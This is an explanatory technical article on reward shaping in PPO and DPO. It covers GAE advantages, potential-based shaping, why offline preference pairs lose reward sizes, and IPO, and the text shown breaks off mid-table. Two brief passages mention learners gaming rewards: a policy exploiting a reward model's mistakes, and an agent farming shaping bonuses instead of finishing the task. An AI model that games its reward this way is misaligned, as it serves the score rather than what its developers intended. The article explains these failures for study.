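# Reward shaping in PPO and DPO, and the trade-offs of offline preference optimisation

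## How PPO and DPO use a reward, and what reward shaping means

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for training a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to write responses that people prefer or that pass some check. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes responses, a scoring function gives each one a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring responses more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It removes the scoring and the sampling, and trains instead on a fixed dataset in which each entry has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. According to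 Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 all used DPO or a variant of it.

Reward shaping means changing the reward so that the model learns faster or learns something different. Suppose a team is training a model to summarise financial reports. The team scores each summary for clarity and subtracts one point if the summary contains a false figure. Too many summaries still contain false figures, so the team shapes the reward by raising the penalty to two points.

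Under PPO, the new penalty takes effect with the next batch: every sampled summary with a false figure gets a lower reward, and the model's update changes accordingly. Under DPO, someone has to recheck the preference pairs to see whether the penalty changes which summary is preferred in any of them. If it doesn't, the dataset is unchanged, and training on it gives the same model. How much this difference matters depends on how each method turns a reward into a change in the model's probabilities.

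### Tokens, preferences and the common objective

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is simply the old one with that token on the end. An end-of-text token closes the response. The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over next tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens:

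$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

One can also treat the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action. PPO works at the token level, while the original derivation of DPO works with whole responses.

For a mathematics problem the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. For a summary or a piece of advice there is usually no such program, and developers fall back on comparisons: people, or another model, look at two responses and pick the better one. To get from comparisons to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance that one response beats another to be a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

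$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt wouldn't change them.

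A reward model is a network that learns to score responses from a file of comparisons. Its training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, and the loss falls as the network scores winners further above losers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model made by taking a language model already trained on human-written examples and adding a layer that outputs a number at every token. Only the number at the end-of-text token counts as the response's score. In one sample response from the paper, the numbers at the first few tokens lie between about −4 and −7, and the last is 0.65. The earlier numbers are a by-product, and the network isn't trained to make them measure how good the response is so far.

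A policy that maximises this score alone will tend to find the reward model's mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns. The standard objective therefore adds a charge for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

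KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and Sharma's paper gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a few high-scoring answers. PPO and DPO both start from this objective.

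### One PPO step

PPO begins by sampling. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model, or the checking program, gives each response one score. The algorithm needs a reward at every token, though, and here the usual solution is crude. Open-source implementations put the entire score on the last token, as *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) points out. The KL charge, by contrast, splits naturally over tokens, because a log-probability is a sum. The reward at token $t$ is then

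$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A single token's KL term can be positive, namely when the policy finds that token less likely than the reference policy did.

Next the algorithm has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. For this it trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given state; write its prediction as $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text just before token $t$. The advantage of a token is how much better things went after it than the critic expected. The standard estimator comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

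$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (for language models it is typically 1, so there is no discount), and the critic's forecast $V$ is zero once the response has ended. $\delta_t$ is the reward at one token plus the change in the critic's forecast. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimator gives to the $\delta$ values of later tokens. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses only $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is biased if the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the forecasts in between cancel, and the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction, which removes the bias but adds noise.

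A four-token response with invented numbers shows the effect. The score is 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Token | Log ratio to reference | Reward $r_t$ | Critic's forecast $V(s_t)$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 1.2 | −0.38 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
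| 4 (end) | 0.3 | 1.97 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The critic's forecast dropped from 1.2 to 0.8 after the second token, so with $\lambda = 0$ PPO would make that token less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO would make it more likely, because the response still turned out well. When the score comes at the end of a long response, the advantages of early tokens depend heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise a hundred tokens later enters the advantage with a weight of about 0.6%. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, adds that a reward on the last token alone may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

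Finally comes the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy now being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the batch. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% less likely. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and PPO keeps correcting it. The clip allows several passes over one batch without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the PPO paper reports an average score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no clip or penalty, where a random policy scores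 0 and the best result scores 1. These tests used very small networks, so the results show why the clip is needed but are otherwise weak evidence about language models. The clip limits how far the policy moves on a single batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from its starting point over the whole run.

Meanwhile, the critic is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions. The trainer then discards the batch and generates the next one with the updated policy. This process takes a lot of memory and compute. Huang and colleagues count three or four models in memory at once, and the policy must also generate text throughout training.

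*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt (64 in that paper) instead of using a critic. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response.

### From the same objective to DPO

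DPO starts from an old result about the KL-regularised objective: one can write down its best policy directly, with no sampling. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective for a single prompt in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

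In the formula, the best policy's odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $\exp$ of the reward difference over $\beta$. A reward difference of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$. The optimum therefore depends on the size of a reward difference as well as its sign.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and Sharma's move was to turn the formula round. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log ratio of a policy $\pi$ to the reference policy, that is, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives

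$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward still contains $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is hard to compute, but this term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The probability of a preference can then be written using the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference policy, which are easy to compute.

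The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to ask it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, usually called the implicit reward. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and Rafailov and Hejna's paper uses this to interpret DPO at the token level.

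For each pair, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. As training goes on, pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight and pairs that it already separates get less. The weight depends on the policy's current implicit rewards, not on how strongly the judge preferred the winner, which the file doesn't record. This is the sense in which Lambert describes DPO as treating every pair equally.

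The derivation is exact for the ideal optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it holds less exactly in a real training run. The loss falls whenever the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, which can happen while both become less likely. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also notes that theory doesn't guarantee how much a lower loss will raise the expected reward.

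A designer's reward enters DPO when somebody builds the preference pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues use a typical method. For open-ended requests, they score several responses to each prompt with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For mathematics problems, they pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one and skip the prompt if the answers are all correct or all wrong. Some recent datasets contain no scores. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the developers took the winning responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the losing ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

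### Three kinds of change to a reward

In reinforcement learning, shaping originally meant adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. The learner may instead collect these extra rewards without reaching the goal. For example, if entering a region earns a bonus and leaving it carries no penalty, repeatedly entering and leaving can earn more reward than finishing the task.

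Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, a "potential", and add to each step's reward the change in that function:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A learner that circles back to where it started gains nothing, because it loses the potential it gained on the way out as it returns. Any other kind of added reward can provably make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the task.

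Potential-based shaping can change which policy is best in tasks that end, such as writing a response. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over an episode of $N$ steps. Nearly all of them cancel, so shaping changes the total reward by $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the learner does, so its potential doesn't affect which policy is best, but the final state can depend on the learner's actions. In his counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1,000, so the learner favours the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this.

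If the potential is the critic's value estimate $V$, the shaped reward is exactly the term $\delta_t$ in PPO's advantage formula. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues describe their estimator as shaping the reward with the critic, then summing the shaped rewards with the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$. They also show that shaping with any potential leaves the true advantages unchanged. Shaping can still change the advantages PPO estimates from limited data with an imperfect critic, so any practical benefit must come from its effect on those estimates.

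People who train language models use "shaping" more broadly, to include new bonuses, caps, penalties and weighted sums of several scores. We can sort these changes by how they affect each response's total reward. In the example, the team has three summaries. A is clear and accurate and scores 6. B is just as clear but has a false figure, so it scores 6 − 1 = 5. C is accurate but clumsy and scores 3.

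| Kind of change | Example | Totals for A, B, C | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One point off for a false figure, at the end | 6, 5, 3 | A and C |
| Redistribution | The same point off, at the token where the figure appears | 6, 5, 3 | A and C |
| Rescaling | Two points off | 6, 4, 3 | A and C |
| Reranking | Five points off | 6, 1, 3 | A and B |

Redistribution moves reward between tokens but keeps each response's total the same. The example is potential-based shaping, where the potential is minus the points lost so far and returns to zero at the end. Any redistribution is potential-based shaping if there is no discount and each token's reward depends only on the text up to that point. The state contains all of that text, so the cumulative difference between the old and new rewards is a potential, and it ends at zero because the totals are equal.

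Rescaling rewards keeps the order of the responses but changes the gaps between their rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy. With a KL penalty it does, because the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$. Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Uneven rescaling, as in the table, changes the odds between particular responses. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of B against C by about 7.4 under the old penalty and by about 2.7 under the two-point penalty, though B has the higher reward in both cases.

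Reranking changes the order of the responses. In the table, increasing the same penalty turns rescaling into reranking, and the point at which the order flips depends on which responses are compared. If C had scored 4.5, the two-point penalty would already have put it above B. A designer who edits a reward therefore has to look at the responses to tell whether the edit rescales or reranks them.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

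The original form of DPO is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of responses that exist before training starts, no matter how much the policy changes. PPO trains on text that the current policy has just written, a difference that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress when comparing the two methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

DPO can be trained offline or online, because its loss accepts pairs from any source, including the policy itself. Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Training is online when $s = 1$, since the latest policy writes every batch, and offline when $s = \infty$. They call values in between semi-online and test refreshes every 5, 10 or 100 updates. A larger $s$ is convenient because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the newest weights. PPO's clipped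 ratio also tolerates a slightly outdated policy, but in practice the sampling model gets new weights after a few updates at most.

In semi-online or online DPO, the scoring function keeps labelling new pairs. The team with the false figures could therefore add a five-point penalty and have it take effect at the next refresh, without revising an old file. The two-point penalty changes a pair only if it changes which of the newly sampled summaries scores highest or lowest. Comparing PPO with ordinary offline DPO varies both the loss and the age of the responses, so an experiment has to hold one fixed to measure the effect of the other.

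## The view that a preference loss discards the shaped reward

On one view, offline DPO discards most of a reward designer's work. Reducing a shaped reward to a record of which response won removes information about which tokens earned the reward and how far the winner was ahead. If this view is right, redistributing or rescaling a reward makes no difference to DPO.

### One coefficient for a whole response

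Most methods for training a language model on its own or other people's text share one form of update. Each token contributes the gradient of its log-probability, and the algorithm decides how much that gradient counts. *DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO into this form. Leaving out a division by the response's length, each response contributes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

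A positive coefficient $g_t$ makes the token more likely after that text, and a negative one makes it less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written examples, $g_t$ is 1 for every token.

For PPO, $g_t$ is the token's advantage, at least on the first pass over a batch, before the clip has any effect. In the four-token example response from the previous section, a single update at $\lambda = 0$ would make the second token less likely and the other three more likely.

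Write $c$ for DPO's weight on a pair, introduced in the previous section. The coefficients are then

$$g_t = \begin{cases} +c & \text{for every token of } y_w,\\ -c & \text{for every token of } y_l.\end{cases}$$

$c$ does not depend on $t$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that DPO does not mask intermediate tokens, so every token in both responses contributes to the gradient.

Suppose a rejected summary of a financial report has 60 tokens, one of which is a false figure. With $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ starts at 0.05. Each token then gets a coefficient of −0.05, including the correct figures and the commas, unless it is part of an opening that both summaries share word for word, where $+c$ and $-c$ cancel. These coefficients stay the same if the designer deducts the point at the false figure instead of at the end of the summary.

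*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) splits the DPO gradient into two parts. The part for the preferred response is supervised fine-tuning with weight $c$. The part for the rejected response is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward. Here that reward is $-c$, regardless of the response's score.

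Yan and colleagues encountered this limitation when they trained a small mathematics model on pairs in which an expert's solution was the winner and the model's own attempt was the loser, even if the attempt was correct. They objected that standard DPO applies the same learning strength to easy and hard problems. They therefore used the checking program's verdicts, which the standard loss leaves out, to set a separate $\beta$ for each of three cases: every attempt at the problem had failed, this attempt had failed but another had succeeded, or this attempt was correct.

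Repeating the DPO derivation token by token doesn't easily solve the problem. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the normaliser, which at the token level is different for each step and depends on all the text so far. Once the two responses diverge, the text so far is different for each, so their normalisers don't cancel as $Z(x)$ does. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a modified loss. *GAW-PO* (October 2026) is a more recent attempt to weight tokens separately.

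These differences separate DPO from PPO with a critic, but not from reinforcement learning in general. GRPO also applies one advantage to a whole response if the reward comes only at the end. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when one correct step in the middle turns a failing solution into a successful one, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler just as strongly as that step. Unlike DPO's coefficient, however, GRPO's depends on the size of the reward and can also include rewards for separate steps.

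### Moving reward between tokens

In a simple example, a three-token response has a total reward of 1, all of it on the last token. A designer redistributes the reward across the tokens as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For simplicity, we assume that the critic predicts zero everywhere, that there is no discounting or KL penalty, and that $\lambda = 0.95$. Each token's advantage is then its own reward plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage.

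| Token | Original reward | PPO advantage | Redistributed reward | PPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.903 | 0.5 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.4 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

PPO now reinforces the third token a tenth as strongly as before, and the first token slightly more strongly. For DPO, the response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, which is 1 in both cases, so the response wins and loses the same comparisons and the preference pairs stay the same. The DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of whole responses, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes.

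The zero critic makes the contrast look larger than it would be later in training. Once the critic has been trained on enough redistributed rewards, it should predict 0.5 less after the first token and 0.9 less after the second, because that much of the reward has already been given. With those predictions, the advantages return to exactly 0.903, 0.950 and 1.000. This is the invariance of potential-based shaping from the previous section. Redistribution therefore changes PPO's updates while the critic is still learning, or where it stays inaccurate. DPO has no critic, so it can't benefit from redistribution even in those cases.

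### Changing the sizes but not the order

The case for lost reward sizes is simpler, and a good critic does not weaken it. Suppose a team trains a model on mathematics problems and gives 1 point for a correct answer plus $w$ points for good formatting. The model has three possible responses to a problem:

- A is correct and badly formatted, with a reward of 1.
- B is correct and well formatted, with a reward of $1 + w$.
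- C is wrong and well formatted, with a reward of $w$.

For every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, the order is B, A, C. A program that labels each pair by comparing scores therefore records that B beats A, A beats C and B beats C, whether $w$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective does change. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal probabilities are proportional to $\exp(r/0.2)$. At $w = 0.1$, this gives 148.4 for A, 244.7 for B and 1.6 for C, which normalise to about 38%, 62% and 0.4%. At $w = 0.3$, the shares are about 18%, 81% and 0.5%. The larger bonus cuts the share of correct but badly formatted answers roughly in half. The team may or may not want this, and can control it by changing $w$.

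An online method responds to $w$ from the first batch. If the policy samples the three responses equally often, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward as GRPO does (but without dividing by the standard deviation), then A's advantage is $(1 - 2w)/3$. That is 0.27 at $w = 0.1$ and 0.13 at $w = 0.3$. Once $w$ exceeds 0.5, the advantage is negative, and the first update makes A less likely even though A is correct and still outscores the wrong answer. A designer could not detect this change from the preference labels, because they are the same on both sides of 0.5.

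### Hard labels and the infinite margin

If the labels don't determine how far B should be ahead of A, something else must. For one pair, let $h$ be the winner's log ratio to the reference policy minus the loser's. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which is 0.69 when $\beta h$ is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. The loss keeps falling as $\beta h$ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite value of $h$ fits the label best.

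In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. Win rates of 100% are common in small datasets. People might prefer one response 80% of the time, but if only one person votes and picks that response, its recorded win rate is 100%.

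This was tested on a toy problem with three options and no prompt. The data had one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, which is the same structure as A, B and C. Each DPO run lasted 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each of several penalty strengths. In every run, the policy ended up choosing the top option every time.

A finite training run stops before the gap becomes infinite, so $\beta$ and the stopping time decide how large it gets. One can calculate this for a single pair if training adjusts a separate score for each of two responses and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $m = \beta h$ be the margin in implicit reward, and let $k$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. For small gradient steps,

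$$m + e^m = 1 + 2\beta^2 k.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the margin is 2.2 at $k = 125$, 4.6 at $k = 1{,}250$ and 6.9 at $k = 12{,}500$. The formula does not include the reward difference that produced the label, so B's lead over A (0.1 when $w = 0.1$) and A's lead over C (0.9) would give the same margin after the same amount of training.

Early stopping doesn't fix this. If training uses all three labels equally in the same simple setting, B's lead over A and A's lead over C (in log-probability) stay equal throughout, because the labels don't distinguish the two gaps. When B reaches 62%, A has 27% and C has 11%. The optimum for $w = 0.1$ also gives B 62%, but it gives C only 0.4%, so DPO stopped at that point would produce the wrong answer, C, about 27 times as often as the optimum. A real language model shares its parameters across responses, so its probabilities won't follow this path exactly,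 but its loss also lacks the reward difference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to stop the gap from growing without limit. Writing $\beta$ for the strength of their KL penalty, the loss for each pair is proportional to

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The loss now rises again if the gap becomes too wide, so $\beta$ keeps its effect however long training lasts. With two options, a uniform reference and one option that is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred option a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, while fully trained DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

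IPO still doesn't recover the designer's reward values. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that its target is a constant margin over the reference policy, so the target is the same whether a pair differs by 0.1 points or 0.9. The table compares the policies for the mathematics example, with $\beta = 0.2$ throughout.

| Policy | A (correct, badly formatted) | B (correct, well formatted) | C (wrong, well formatted) |
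|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised optimum, $w = 0.1$ | 38% | 62% | 0.4% |
| KL-regularised optimum, $w = 0.3$ | 18% | 81% | 0.5% |
| DPO at convergence, any $w$ between 0 and 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| IPO at convergence, any $w$ between 0 and 1 | 15% | 82% | 3% |

IPO's result is close to the optimum for $w = 0.3$ by coincidence, since it would be the same if the team had chosen 0.01 or 0.99.

PPO can also run into the infinite margin, because a reward model trained on hard labels fits them best when its reward differences are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that PPO is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the labels fully, which keeps its rewards finite. The size of those rewards then depends partly on how developers trained the reward model. The contrast with DPO is clearest when PPO gets its reward directly from a designer's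 formula, as in the mathematics example.

### What still reaches DPO

The view is too strong if it means that DPO cannot respond to the reward at all. A reward change that reranks the responses does affect DPO, provided that someone relabels the pairs. Once $w$ passes 1, the wrong answer C scores higher than the correct answer A, and the label for that pair flips. The effect depends on how the team builds its dataset. If it pairs only the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as Lanchantin and colleagues do, the dataset contains only B against C when $w$ is below 1 and only B against A when $w$ is above 1. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 would then have no effect, but raising it further to 1.1 would train the model against a correct answer.

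Repeated human votes on the same pair can also preserve some information about the size of the reward difference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats the dataset as counts of several votes on each pair, with the Bradley-Terry model giving the probability of each vote's outcome. If a response wins $a$ of $n$ votes, the best-fitting margin is $\log\big(a/(n-a)\big)$, which is finite as long as each response has won at least once. Given unlimited votes from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a policy flexible enough to fit them, DPO would recover the KL-regularised optimum exactly.

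However, small differences take many votes to detect. In the mathematics example, such judges would prefer B to A 52.5% of the time at $w = 0.1$ and 57.4% of the time at $w = 0.3$. With 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, about as large as the difference between those two rates. It would take several hundred votes on this one pair to tell the two values of $w$ apart with any confidence.

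The votes don't all have to be on the same pair. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, rewrite the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, so that the preference data enter through one score per response:

$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tfrac12.$$

This is the response's average chance of beating another sampled response, minus a half. A response can get a graded score from being compared once with each of many others. The grading reflects reward size only if the judges are less consistent when two responses are close, as human judges often are. A program that compares two scores gives the same result every time, so $s(y)$ depends only on a response's rank among the alternatives. In the mathematics example, if a response ties with a copy of itself, the scores are $+1/3$ for B, 0 for A and $-1/3$ for C, for every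 $w$ between 0 and 1. A team can also have the program record each reward difference, and change the loss to use it through soft labels or margins.

Other methods that learn from comparisons also lose information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from comparisons alone, because they don't show how to weigh a large improvement on one prompt against a small one on another. The result applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model learned from comparisons. The view is therefore strongest when a numerical reward already exists and someone converts it into pairs.

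The original DPO paper contains an experiment of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score continuations of film reviews written by GPT-2-large. They trained DPO only on which of two continuations scored higher, and gave one version of PPO the actual scores. Across a range of penalty strengths, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, so it could raise the score without the sizes of the score differences. But the experiment dates from 2023, used a model that is tiny by current standards, and rewarded a single quality. It tested how efficiently each method made the reviews more positive, not whether DPO could strike the particular balance between two qualities that the designer sets with $w$.

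The argument from gradients also has a weakness, because equal coefficients don't produce equal changes in probability. If a token already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to its logit is 0.01 times the coefficient, while for a token with a probability of 0.2 it is 0.8 times the coefficient. Over a whole dataset, the gradients for tokens that appear in similar contexts in winners and losers also largely cancel, so the net effect falls on the tokens that distinguish good responses from bad ones. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out the false statements in a summary, although the model had never been given token-level rewards.

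## The view that DPO already represents dense rewards

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a DPO-trained model contains a reward for every token, and that these rewards can stand in for any dense reward a designer might write. Their argument is a reply to the complaint that DPO ignores where in a response the reward falls. If they are right, DPO ignores this because moving reward between tokens doesn't change the best policy.

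### From token rewards to log ratios

Suppose a designer gives each token a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$ that depends on the text so far and on the token itself. The optimal value $V^*(s_t)$ is the most future reward, after KL charges, that any policy can expect from the text $s_t$. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ scores a single choice of next token, assuming that the best policy writes everything after it. The Bellman equation links the two:

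$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The middle term is the part of the token's KL charge that comes from the reference policy, and $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. The best policy then has the form

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A language model already computes its probabilities this way. It gives every possible next token a number called a logit, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. The best policy's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, are therefore its Q-values, up to a constant shared by all the next tokens. Conversely, treating any language model's logits as Q-values and applying the Bellman equation gives a token reward for which that model is optimal, though the reward may be strange.

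Taking logarithms of the second equation and substituting the first gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit reward of one token. The right side is the designer's reward plus the change in optimal value, which is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. When the rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus $V^*(s_1)$, the value of the prompt alone. This value equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ of the original derivation and also cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Comparing whole responses therefore avoids the normalisers that Zhu and colleagues encountered when they compared separate tokens.

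For example, a response might have only two tokens. The first is "exactly" or "roughly", and the second is the right figure or a wrong one. An exact claim earns 2 points if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a rough claim earns 1 point with either figure. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The designer could give all the points at the end, or give 1 point for either first token and add or subtract any difference at the second.

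| Token | Reward paid at the end | Reward spread over both tokens | Log ratio under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exactly" | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
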